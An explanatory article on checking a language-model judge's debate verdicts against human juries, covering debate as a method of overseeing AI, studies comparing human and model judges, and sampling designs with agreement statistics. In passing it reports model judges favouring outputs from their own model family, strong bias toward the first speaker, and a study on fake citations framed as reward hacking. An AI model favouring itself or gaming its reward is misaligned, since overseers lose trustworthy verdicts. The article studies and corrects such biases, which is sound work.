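# Checking a language model's debate verdicts against a human jury: sampling, agreement statistics and sample sizes

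## Why a model's debate verdicts are checked by a human jury

In AI safety research, a debate involves two debaters, usually AI systems, who argue for opposing answers to a question before a judge, who picks the winner. Researchers study debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Someone who could not answer a hard question alone may still be able to tell which debater made the better case. In the original proposal, the judge is a person. Researchers now often use a language model instead, which is faster and much cheaper but can leave them with thousands of verdicts that nobody has looked at.

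One way to check those verdicts is to have people judge some of the same debates. The *model judge* is the language model that reads a debate and names the winner. The *human jury* is a small group of people, the *jurors*, who judge the same debate independently and whose votes are combined into one verdict. The jury cannot read every debate, so it judges a randomly selected set, the *subsample*.

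### What the judge of a debate decides

The idea goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which describes a game between two debaters and a judge. Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximize its chance of winning.

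Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument the debaters chose to pursue, not a full comparison of the two places, so the debate stays short enough for a person to read. Whether the method works depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues leave to experiment.

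Debaters try to win the judge's verdict. If the judge tends to favour long speeches, a debater trained on its verdicts will learn to make them, even if they are no more truthful than short ones. A flaw in the judge can therefore spread to everything that depends on its decisions.

### Why models judge in place of people

Irving and colleagues expected human time to be scarce, so they suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge most debates. They reasoned that the predictor could be weaker than the debaters because judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. To check the predictor, they proposed showing the same debate to it and to a human, then measuring how closely their verdicts match. Their first experiment also used a machine as judge. Two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, and with six pixels visible, the debate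 raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

A model judge costs much less than human judges. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* compared five model judges on pairs of answers and put the cost of one evaluation at about $0.001 for a cheap configuration and $0.015 for an expensive one. At those rates, 2,000 verdicts cost between $2 and $30. Debate transcripts can be much longer than those answers, so judging them would cost more, but still far less than paying three people to read each one. Google Cloud's *Prompting for judge model customization* gives the same reason for using a judge model, calling human judges "expensive and time consuming".

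Few research groups could have people judge every debate in a large study. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A strong model proposes a solution and argues for it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model rules on whether the solution is correct. Unlike in the classic game, the critic is free to side with the proposer. The study ran three pairings of debater and judge on the programming problems and two on the puzzles, which comes to roughly 3,000 debates if every pairing went through its full set. The comparison condition, *consultancy*, in which the proposer argues unopposed, would add about as many again.

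Elasky and colleagues did not need human judges because they could check answers directly, by running a program's tests or comparing a puzzle solution with the hidden grid. But much of the interest in debate is in questions that can't be checked this way, and they treat it as an open hypothesis that their results carry over to those questions. For such questions, a human jury is often the best check available, though an imperfect one.

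### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory has run 2,000 debates between systems A and B to find out which wins more often. Its model judge reads all 2,000 and names A the winner in 56% of them. The laboratory then draws 300 of the debates at random and puts each before a jury of three, whose majority decides. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes three to five ratings per item and a majority vote as standard practice. The study it covers found that capturing the full range of human opinion generally takes more than ten raters per item, but that a comparison with the majority verdict works better with many items and few raters on each.

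The 300 pairs of verdicts come out like this:

| | Jury names A | Jury names B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model names A** | 132 | 36 | 168 |
| **Model names B** | 21 | 111 | 132 |
| **Total** | 153 | 147 | 300 |

The model picks A as the winner in 168 of the 300 debates, or 56%. This is the same share as in the full set, though a real sample would rarely match it exactly. The juries pick A in 153, or 51%. The model and the jury pick the same winner in 243 debates, or 81%. The other 57 debates, where they pick different winners, are *discordant pairs*. The *overall shift* is the model's share for A minus the juries' share, here five percentage points.

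A difference of five percentage points in A's share of the wins matters to this laboratory. With 56% of the wins, A looks like the stronger debater. With 51%, the two systems are about level, and the laboratory might well choose between them on price.

### Three questions that a human check may answer

The 81% measures how often the model's verdict on a debate matches the jury's and so could replace it. This matters most to someone who needs each verdict to be sound, for instance because it will reward one debater and penalise the other. An *agreement coefficient* refines this measure, usually by also allowing for matches that would happen by chance.

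The agreement rate doesn't show whether the model leans to one side. That depends on the 57 disagreements, not the 243 agreements. The model chose A in 36 of the disagreements and B in 21. If the split had been 29 to 28, agreement would still be 81%, and the model would be giving A a third of a percentage point more than the juries did. If the model had chosen A in all 57, agreement would again be 81%, but the difference would be 19 points. This difference is relative to the juries, so either a model that favours A or jurors who favour B would produce the same results.

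Neither the agreement nor the shift shows whether the model is right, because a jury can be wrong too. Debate exists for questions that people find hard to judge unaided, so nobody should treat a jury's verdict as an answer key. Suppose that exactly one side is right in each debate and that the juries picked it in 240 of the 300. The model differs from them on 57. The table is then consistent with the model picking the right side in only 183 debates (61%), if the juries were right in all 57, or in 297 (99%), if they were wrong in all 57.

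A judge's lean is much easier to see with an answer key, because its verdicts can be compared with the truth. Elasky and colleagues found that under consultancy their judges tended to accept the proposer's answer, even when it was wrong. Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairings, where it cut the rate at which the judge endorsed wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points while the rate at which it rejected right answers stayed roughly flat. A judge that always says "correct" does well on plain accuracy when most answers are correct, so for their main score they scored the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and averaged the two.

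### Random error and bias

Some of a model judge's disagreements with the jury are random errors, with no consistent direction. A judge that is given the same transcript twice may name A the first time and B the second. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that when model judges scored generated text, their scores for the same item varied so much from run to run that in the worst case the ratings were "almost arbitrary". Random error makes any single verdict less trustworthy and lowers agreement with the jury.

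Bias is error that consistently goes in one direction. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared nine models' judgements with those of human experts on more than 5,000 prompt-response pairs, to separate favouritism from real differences in quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded, systematically gave higher scores to their own outputs and to those of other models from the same family. The laboratory would have reason to worry about this bias if system A came from the same developer as the model judge.

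Model judges differ in their biases, sometimes in opposite directions. Soumik found that Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o showed almost no preference. The largest bias in that comparison was for style, mostly a preference for markdown formatting over plain prose. A laboratory therefore has to measure the bias of the judge it uses, on debates of the kind it runs, because there is no single bias it can subtract for all model judges.

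Judging 20,000 debates instead of 2,000 reduces the effect of random errors in individual verdicts, but not the effect of bias. A judge that favours A will favour it across all 20,000 debates, and the larger sample will make the result look more certain. Running the judge again on the same transcripts doesn't expose the bias either, because a biased judge can give the same verdicts every time.

Random error still shifts the totals slightly, by pulling them towards an even split. Suppose juries would give A 60 debates out of 100, and the model reverses one verdict in ten at random. A keeps 54 of its 60 wins and gains 4 of B's 40, so it ends with 58. In the invented example, the model's figure is 56% and the juries' is 51%. Random error alone would tend to bring the model's figure closer to 50% than the juries', so the gap suggests that the model may lean towards one side. But 57 disagreements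 could also split 36 to 21 by chance, and a statistical test is needed to find out how likely that is.

### Present practice

Most human checks of model judges are simpler than this. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes the common routine. Experts rate a convenience sample, meaning whatever items are easiest to get, and the researchers measure agreement between the experts and the model. If agreement is above some threshold, they treat the model as a valid replacement, discard the experts' ratings and use only the model's from then on.

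Google's developer guide *Build an expert judge* recommends a similar check on a small scale, using labels from experts in the relevant field. It prefers thirty good labels to 300 from non-experts. It accepts a single expert as a start, but warns that the judge will then inherit that person's biases. This is sensible advice for tuning a judge's instructions, but thirty labels are very few for finding a lean of five points, which amounts to one or two verdicts in thirty debates.

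In the invented example, a laboratory following this routine would find 81% agreement, which is above a threshold of, say, 80%. It would then declare the model judge valid and publish 56% for A. It would leave out the juries' 51%, the only number that would have given it reason to hesitate.

Kim also objects that high agreement does not show that the model and experts are rating the same thing, and that researchers rarely justify the size of the sample they check. A single agreement figure can also hide large differences between kinds of item. Kim cites work by Kumar and colleagues on empathic communication, in which agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of a conversation, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

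In its guidance on auditing model judges, Google has since warned that overall agreement is misleading when most items in a test set are valid, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. If 90 answers out of 100 are acceptable, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time but catches no errors. Google asks for agreement figures that correct for chance, and for repeated runs on the same item to check whether the scores change.

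It also recommends running at least two different models on the same output and watching for disagreement, which can flag problems without immediate human review. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it will miss any bias that the models share. Three of the five judges that Soumik tested preferred longer answers. If two of those three checked each other on debates in which A makes the longer speeches, they could agree very well while both giving A too many wins.

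## How human and model judges have differed on debates

Several experiments have had people and language models judge the same kinds of debate. Most used questions with known answers, so the researchers could score both for accuracy. In the first, people judged more accurately than models. In later experiments, models have done as well as people or better, partly because the models already knew many of the answers.

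### Debates about a story the judge has not read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used only human judges. Two debaters who had read a science-fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story and saw only the arguments and some short quotations. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies, in which a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

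Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same task, but with language models as debaters and with model judges as well as human ones. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one, compared with 76% and 48% for model judges. Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for both groups, and model judges were 12 points less accurate than humans with or without it.

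The model judges were also strongly biased towards one position in the transcript and towards longer arguments. To limit these biases, Khan and colleagues had the models judge every debate twice, reversing the debaters' order the second time, and capped transcripts at 900 words. The team trained 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and how well they explained their choices. All the models in that comparison are long out of date, so the 12-point gap is weak evidence about current ones.

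### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied debates about COVID-19, a subject on which judges already have opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another that it was false over three rounds, and the judge could question them after each round. Human accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debate sessions, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% under consultancy.

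GPT-4o, judging with no special instructions, was right 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as the human judges. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, was right 70.7% of the time. The researchers then gave GPT-4o personas that copied the human participants' age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the debaters knew the judge's persona and 77.3% when they didn't.

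It is odd that a model judges facts better when it plays a person, especially as many of these people were sceptics. A later experiment that gave models beliefs in a similar way found no such improvement, so a laboratory shouldn't rely on personas to improve its judge.

### Judges who start out wrong

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe that later experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology, such as quantum computers and synthetic embryos. For each pair, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another argued for the false one. Judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

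The study collected 507 human decisions over five experiments, but its main result comes from 92 of them, made by people who each read one debate alone and then answered the question it was about. Of these 92 people, 38 (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right after it. Nineteen switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, and the change was statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests).

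The starting figure of 41.3% was low compared with 50% to 52% in the other four experiments, so part of the rise may be due to chance. In two of those four, people also read a debate alone and answered before discussing it with others. Including them brings the total to 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This ten-point gain is probably the better estimate of how much reading a debate improved people's accuracy.

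Unlike the human judges, the five commercial models were right 85% to 93% of the time before any debate, probably because the facts were in their training data. Carro and colleagues therefore ran a second version, in which the instructions gave the model a general belief about the topic, true in half the runs and false in the other half. This lowered the models' starting accuracy to about 50%. The table gives accuracy before and after the debate, in per cent, with an asterisk where the change was statistically significant.

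| Judge | No injected belief | Injected belief |
|---|---|---|
| People (the 92) | 41.3 → 57.6* | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 → 90.4* | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.9 | 53.8 → 60.9* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 79.0 | 52.3 → 50.8 |

Without injected beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved reliably. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though not significantly (p = 0.068), and was still right 79% of the time after the decline, about 20 percentage points more often than the human judges. The paper's title refers to how much a debate changes a judge's accuracy, and a judge that starts at 93% has little room to improve.

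The injected beliefs allow a fairer comparison of how judges respond to being wrong. Among the 92 people, those who began with the false general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4% accuracy on the specific question. GPT-5.2 with a false belief fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, so the debate seems to have entrenched the error, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. But a model instructed to hold a belief is not much like a person who holds one. The models were instructed to answer from the assigned viewpoint but also to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results may reflect how models handle that conflict.

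They also suggest that debate helped Khan and colleagues' models more than theirs because those models had never seen the stories and could learn about them only from the debaters. On a familiar topic, a model judge may pick the side it already agreed with, regardless of who argued better. This is a concern for the laboratory in the invented example if it wants to know which system is the better debater.

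The small open models in the study had a cruder bias towards the side that argued first. Llama-3.1-8B, with no injected belief, was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side argued first and 42.4% when it argued second. Its average accuracy over both orders was 63%, so someone who saw only the average would take it for a mediocre judge and miss its strong preference for the first speaker. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect of order.

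### Scores for whole speeches

Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, studied single speeches instead of two-sided debates. They had 23 models score 631 opening speeches from 1 to 5 and compared the models' scores with those of 15 people per speech. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and the rest came from older automatic systems, some of which stitched together arguments that people had written.

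The larger models ranked the speeches much as people did. Averaged for each source of speeches, the scores from five of the strongest model judges correlated with human scores at 0.85 to 0.92. When models replaced one of two human raters, some agreed with the remaining rater at least as well as the two people had agreed with each other.

Strong models tended to score speeches lower than people did, but not evenly. Qwen2.5-72B gave speeches by human experts about 4, as people did, but it gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points below the human scores. Marking every speech down by the same amount would leave the winners unchanged, but marking down only one kind of speaker can change the winner of a close debate. This uneven marking resembles a *differential shift*, a lean that is larger for some kinds of debate than for others.

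Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. The best judge from each model family scored these above the human experts' speeches. No person scored them, so people might have agreed, or the models might favour prose like their own. One of the judges, GPT-4.1-mini, came from the same family as the writer, and *Play Favorites* found favouritism in pairings of this kind. The low marks for GPT-2's speeches count against a general preference for machine-written text, but those speeches were much weaker than anything GPT-4.1 would write.

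### Why equal accuracy does not mean agreement

Rahman and colleagues found that people judged debates with 70.1% accuracy and GPT-4o with 69.8%. This similarity doesn't prove that the model can stand in for the people, because the two could be right about different debates.

Take two judges who each pick the right side in 70% of debates. Suppose their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely. They give the same verdict when both are right and also, since there are only two sides, when both are wrong:

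$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58$$

Two judges with 70% accuracy and independent errors agree on only 58% of debates, while a coin flip would match either judge's verdict on 50%. For judges with accuracies $p$ and $q$, the agreement rate is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. If the errors are not independent, agreement between two judges with 70% accuracy can range from 40%, if they never err on the same debate, to 100%, if they err on exactly the same debates.

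Real judges usually agree more often than independence would predict, because some debates are easier than others. Suppose both judges are right 90% of the time on an easy half of the debates and 50% of the time on a hard half. Each is right 70% of the time overall. They agree on 82% of the easy debates and 50% of the hard ones, or 66% overall, even though their errors are independent within each half.

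Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o without a persona gave the same verdict as the human judge 67.9% of the time, about ten points more than independent errors would produce. The example above shows that differences in difficulty could account for most of this excess, so the excess is weak evidence that GPT-4o judges as people do. With personas, GPT-4o was more accurate but agreed with people slightly less often, 66.1% of the time.

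The researchers reran the procedure for each claim a person had judged, this time with a model as judge. Because judges in this study could question the debaters, the model apparently didn't read the same transcript as the person, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the two debates. This can't happen in the invented example, where the model and the juries read the same transcripts. Carro and colleagues compared only accuracies, but their models judged the same set of debates that the people drew from, and the data are public, so someone could still calculate the agreement.

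Human and model judges can also be equally accurate even if the model is biased toward one answer. With 67.9% agreement over 448 sessions, the person and the model differed in about 144, and with equal accuracy each must have been right in about half of those. If the model had answered "true" and the person "false" in all 144, and half of those claims were true, the two accuracies would still match, but the model would have answered "true" 32 percentage points more often than the people. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the accuracy figures alone cannot rule it out.

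### What a human jury can be a reference for

Whether a disagreement with the jury counts against the model depends on what the debate is about.

If the question has a known answer, that answer is the reference for scoring both the model and the human jury, and the jury may score poorly. People in Carro and colleagues' study were right about 59% of the time after a debate, and a majority vote among three of them was right only 62.5% of the time. If the errors were independent, a model that is right 90% of the time would agree with such individuals on just 57% of debates, so a laboratory that rejected the model for low agreement would be rejecting the more accurate judge.

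Most of the evidence on human and model judges comes from questions with known answers, because accuracy on them is easy to score. A laboratory could check a model's verdicts on these questions without a jury. But Carro and colleagues point out that the topics on which people hold the strongest views often have no agreed answer.

A model judge alone can't settle questions of persuasion, because the answers depend on how people react. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. This result makes it more plausible that people would have scored GPT-4.1's speeches highly, although persuading someone in conversation is not the same as impressing a rater.

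The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length. Jurors may also be swayed by the quantity of information. A verdict that rewards quantity is correct if a laboratory wants to know which debater persuades people, but a mistake if it wants to know which debater is right.

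Questions of value, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre, have no answer key. Jurors are there partly to supply their prior opinions, so the result will depend on who sits on the jury. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), which shares several authors with Carro and colleagues' later study, used subjective questions and scored debaters by how often the judge picked their side. It warns that the judge's own beliefs may affect that score. Carro and colleagues add that such questions could show whether a debate changes people's opinions, but a change would not necessarily mean that their judgement had improved.

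*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) assumes that people have true preferences which are hard for them to work out but easy for an AI. If that is right, jurors can be wrong even about what they themselves would want on reflection, so their verdict after one reading is good but not conclusive evidence about human values.

### Whether a model could be the better judge

There are good reasons to trust the model over the jury. In Carro and colleagues' study, the commercial models were right far more often than the people. Models can also be more consistent. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 models with human raters, on material other than debates, and found four that agreed with the human consensus more closely than human raters normally do. Debates may also become harder for people to judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that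 people may be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie when both are beyond their reasoning, or to follow a very long debate.

The accuracy figures support this case less than they seem to. In Carro and colleagues' study, the models were already more accurate than people before anyone read a debate, so their lead shows greater prior knowledge rather than better judgment of arguments. In Khan and colleagues' study, where neither people nor models could have answered from prior knowledge, people did better. The models in that study were old, and a current model might well reverse the result, but none of these studies tested one. Even the newest judges in these studies, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, already have successors.

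A model's stated confidence is also a poor guide to when to trust it. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who read a debate were 61% accurate overall, and those who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were 74% accurate. But Claude Sonnet 4, when given a false belief, was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

The other reply is that oversight has to connect to human judgement somewhere. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes recursive reward modelling, in which models score other models' work in a hierarchy whose top level still relies on human judgement. A laboratory that checks its model judge only against other models lacks that connection. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), an entry in a competition on automated debate, found that leading model judges often agreed strongly with one another, partly because some came from the same model family. Accuracy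 estimates based on that consensus did not reliably match the competition's official scores.

A laboratory can keep a link to human judgement without siding with the jury in every disagreement. The invented example has 57 discordant pairs, few enough for someone to read them all. If the debates are about facts, that person can look up the answers, and may find that the model was right in most of the 36 debates that it gave to A and the juries gave to B. The juries' 51% would then be doubtful. If the debates are about values, or the laboratory wants to know whom people find persuasive, there are no answers to look up, and the 51% is the better estimate, within its sampling error, of how people like these jurors would decide.

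## Choosing which debates the humans judge

Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 debates and can afford jury verdicts on 300 of them. If someone picks the 300 by hand, perhaps because they are short or look interesting, the agreement rate describes those debates, and nobody can tell how far it applies to the other 1,700. Choosing the 300 at random, with known selection probabilities, avoids this problem and costs almost nothing extra.

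### From the list to the draw

The laboratory first lists every debate that its conclusion will cover, one per row. A debate gets only one row even if the model judged it twice, once in each speaker order, as Khan and colleagues' models did.

A complete list keeps the laboratory from checking only the debates that are easy to check. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes research that compared a model judge with people only in English, then relied on it in French, German, Italian and Chinese. Researchers have tested models most in English, so English was the language that least needed the check.

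*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) found the most errors in a group of cases that its model judge never examined. An automatic verifier checked whether citations were real, and the judge did not review those the verifier accepted. People then labelled a sample that included this group. The verifier was right in only 12 of the 20 cases it had accepted, while the judge was right in 43 of the 45 cases where it had overruled the verifier and called a citation real. Twenty cases is a small sample, but people would have missed all eight errors if this group had been left out.

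Before the draw, the laboratory removes any debates that it used to tune the judge's prompt. People who tune a prompt usually try several versions and keep the one that best matches some human verdicts, so the winning version's score is partly luck. Suppose a laboratory tries 20 prompts on 30 debates, and each prompt would agree with juries 80% of the time in the long run. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 92% on those 30 debates, on average, but only 80% on new ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, observes that systems for building model judges rarely keep tuning data separate from test data, although doing so is normal practice in machine learning. In the invented example, the laboratory tuned its judge on earlier debates, so all 2,000 are available for the draw.

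Next, the laboratory fixes each debate's *inclusion probability*, its chance of entering the subsample. In the example, this is 300/2,000, or 15%, for every debate. The probabilities can differ between debates, but the laboratory has to know them, and none can be zero, because no later calculation can correct for excluding debates that had no chance of selection. Fixing the probabilities in advance stops anyone from adjusting the selection after seeing some of the juries' verdicts.

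A computer then draws the debates, using a random number generator that starts from a number called a seed. The same program, seed and list always produce the same 300 debates, so if the laboratory records all three, an outsider can repeat the draw and confirm that nobody swapped one debate for another. Someone could still try fifty seeds and keep the draw they like best. To prevent this, the laboratory can announce beforehand that the seed will be a number it doesn't control, such as a lottery result on a given date.

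Some juries won't finish, and they are more likely to give up on long or tedious debates. The laboratory can draw spare debates at the start and use them in order, which at least keeps staff from choosing easy replacements. It should still report which debates the juries abandoned, because verdicts on the spares can't show what the juries would have decided in those debates.

### Easy and contested debates

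In *simple random sampling*, every possible set of 300 debates has the same chance of selection. The design is easy to carry out, and the unweighted percentages in the subsample are unbiased estimates for the whole list. But jurors spend most of their time on debates where they and the model agree.

Suppose that 1,600 of the 2,000 debates are easy, and that the model and the juries would agree on 90% of them. The other 400 are contested, with 45% agreement. Agreement over the full list is then

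$$\frac{1600 \times 0.90 + 400 \times 0.45}{2000} = \frac{1440 + 180}{2000} = 0.81$$

If the laboratory sent the juries only contested debates, where the model seems to need checking most, it would find 45% agreement and might discard a judge that matches the juries on 81% of all debates. It would also miss 160 of the 380 discordant pairs in the full list (42%), because those are among the easy debates.

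Drawing 150 debates from each group covers both, but it skews the overall agreement rate. On average, the juries would agree with the model on 135 of the easy debates and 67.5 of the contested ones, or 202.5 out of 300. That is 67.5%, well below the true figure, because contested debates make up half of the subsample but only a fifth of the list.

To correct this, the laboratory weights each debate by one divided by its inclusion probability. An easy debate had a 150/1,600 chance of being selected, so it represents 10.67 debates on the list. A contested debate had a 150/400 chance, so it represents 2.67. The weighted number of agreements is 135 × 10.67 + 67.5 × 2.67 = 1,620, or 81% of 2,000.

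The general formula, which statisticians call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of debates on the list, $S$ is the subsample, $\pi_i$ is the inclusion probability of debate $i$ and $y_i$ is whatever the laboratory wants to average. For agreement, $y_i$ is 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 if they don't. For the overall shift, it is 1 if the model names A and the jury B, −1 if the reverse happens and 0 if they match.

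Debate $i$ enters the subsample with probability $\pi_i$ and then counts as $y_i/\pi_i$, so on average it contributes $y_i$, just as it would if juries judged the whole list. The estimator is therefore unbiased, even if the laboratory sorted the debates into groups badly, though poor sorting makes the estimate less precise.

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, used this kind of design. Two model judges assessed 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled all 252, plus 252 sampled from the 2,748 on which the judges agreed. After weighting, the judge the study adopted matched the human on 91.4% of verdicts. It matched the human on only about three in five of the disagreements, so its agreement without weights would have been roughly 77%.

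A laboratory has to sort its debates before the juries vote, using signs of difficulty it already has. It might call a debate contested if the model reports low confidence, reverses its verdict on a second run or disagrees with another model. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) gives some reason to distrust such signs. When three model judges scored legal reasoning for comprehensiveness, their agreement was 0.41 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, while three people reached only 0.09. Yet each model's scores correlated only weakly with the human average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The correlations are weak partly because the human average can't be very reliable when the people agree so little. Still, debates on which several models agree may contain many discordant pairs, so the easy group needs a substantial share of the jurors' time.

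Oversampling also helps when one verdict is rare. In one of the checks reported in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), the model judge agreed with the human labels on 102 of 105 responses, but it had called every response faithful, including the three that weren't. If A won nearly all of a laboratory's debates, a simple random sample would contain too few wins for B to expose a judge that always named A. Drawing more of the debates that a second model gave to B might help. The judge's own verdicts couldn't be used for this, since it would have given no debates to B.

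### When each design gains precision

In *stratified sampling*, the laboratory divides the list into groups, called *strata*, and draws a set number of debates from each. It can take 150 easy and 150 contested debates, as above, or keep the list's proportions and take 240 and 60. In the proportional version, every debate has the same 15% chance of being drawn, so unweighted percentages are correct.

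The table compares the designs by their *standard error*, roughly the typical distance between the estimate from one draw and the true figure. The calculations assume an overall shift of five points in both groups and ignore the small gain in precision from sampling a finite list. All figures are in percentage points.

| Design for 300 debates | Agreement, all debates | Overall shift | Agreement, contested debates |
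|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 2.3 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 240 easy, 60 contested | 2.0 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 150 easy, 150 contested | 2.1 | 2.4 | 4.1 |

Proportional strata improve the estimate of agreement because the number of contested debates no longer varies from draw to draw. Simple random sampling would need about 380 debates to estimate agreement as precisely. Proportional strata don't improve the estimate of the overall shift, because the shift is the same in both groups. Taking 150 debates from each group improves that estimate slightly, because the jury spends more time on contested debates, where discordant pairs are common. Its main benefit is a much better estimate for the contested debates. Kim proposes a rule for dividing human reviews between strata more exactly. The total number of debates to draw depends on the smallest shift that the laboratory needs to detect.

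Stratifying helps most when debates are similar within each stratum and different between strata on the quantity being estimated. For estimating agreement, the model's confidence is a natural choice of stratifying variable if it predicts where juries will disagree with the model. A laboratory that suspects a differential shift between long and short speeches can stratify by speech length to get enough of both. In a tournament between many systems, stratifying by system pair ensures that every pairing appears, and stratifying by topic ensures that every topic does.

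*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) checked its model judge on a stratified random sample of 320 responses, which covered different models, tasks and domains, among other features. Crossing many features soon becomes impractical, because five features with four levels each make 1,024 strata, more than three times the number of debates the juries can judge.

*Cluster sampling* draws whole topics and has juries judge every debate on the chosen ones. It saves time if jurors need background reading, because they can use the same reading for several debates. It usually costs precision, because a model that misjudges one debate on a topic is more likely to misjudge the next. With $m$ debates per topic and a correlation of $\rho$ between debates on the same topic, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of about

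$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With ten debates on each of 30 topics and a correlation of 0.1 within topics, the variance of the estimate is 1.9 times what it would be if the debates were drawn independently. The 300 debates would then give about the same precision as 158 independent ones.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared a model judge with experts on many separate checks from 135 submissions. It measured the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole submissions, a method known as a cluster bootstrap. A laboratory that samples topics should resample whole topics in the same way, or it will report too small a margin of error.

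### Choosing debates to save jury time

In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (2026), Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues tried to reduce the number of human labels needed by choosing items more carefully. The items were relevance judgements, which grade how well a document answers a search query. The researchers drew one model judgement at a time, looked up the existing human label and stopped once the 95% margin of error fell to 0.05. They ran this on three document collections with three models.

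The grade a model had given was the best single predictor of where it had gone wrong, since each model made more mistakes with some grades than with others. Stratifying by that grade cut the labels needed to estimate the *mean absolute error*, the average gap between model and human grades, by 12% to 76%. The largest saving, 86%, came from stratifying by both the grade and the model's probability for it, which reduced the labels needed for Qwen3 30B on one collection from 824 to 115. Merlo and colleagues got this result with the best of several numbers of strata they tried, and a laboratory wouldn't know in advance which number would work best.

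The savings were much smaller for Cohen's kappa, an agreement coefficient, reaching at most 20% on two collections. On the third, stratifying increased the number of labels needed. For one model, the number rose from 1,298 under simple random sampling to 1,782 with three strata and 3,025 with two. Merlo and colleagues attribute this to the uneven strata, since over 85% of the items fell into one of them.

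The large gains in precision for mean absolute error do not carry over to the invented example, even though with only two possible verdicts that error is the share of debates on which the model and the jury disagree. The juries agree with the model on 79% of the debates it gives to A and 84% of those it gives to B, so the model's verdict is a poor predictor of where they will disagree. Stratifying by that verdict, with proportional allocation, would leave the standard error of agreement at about 2.3 points. It would, however, cut the standard error of A's share of the juries' verdicts from 2.9 to 2.3 points, because juries name A in 79% of the first group and 16% of the second.

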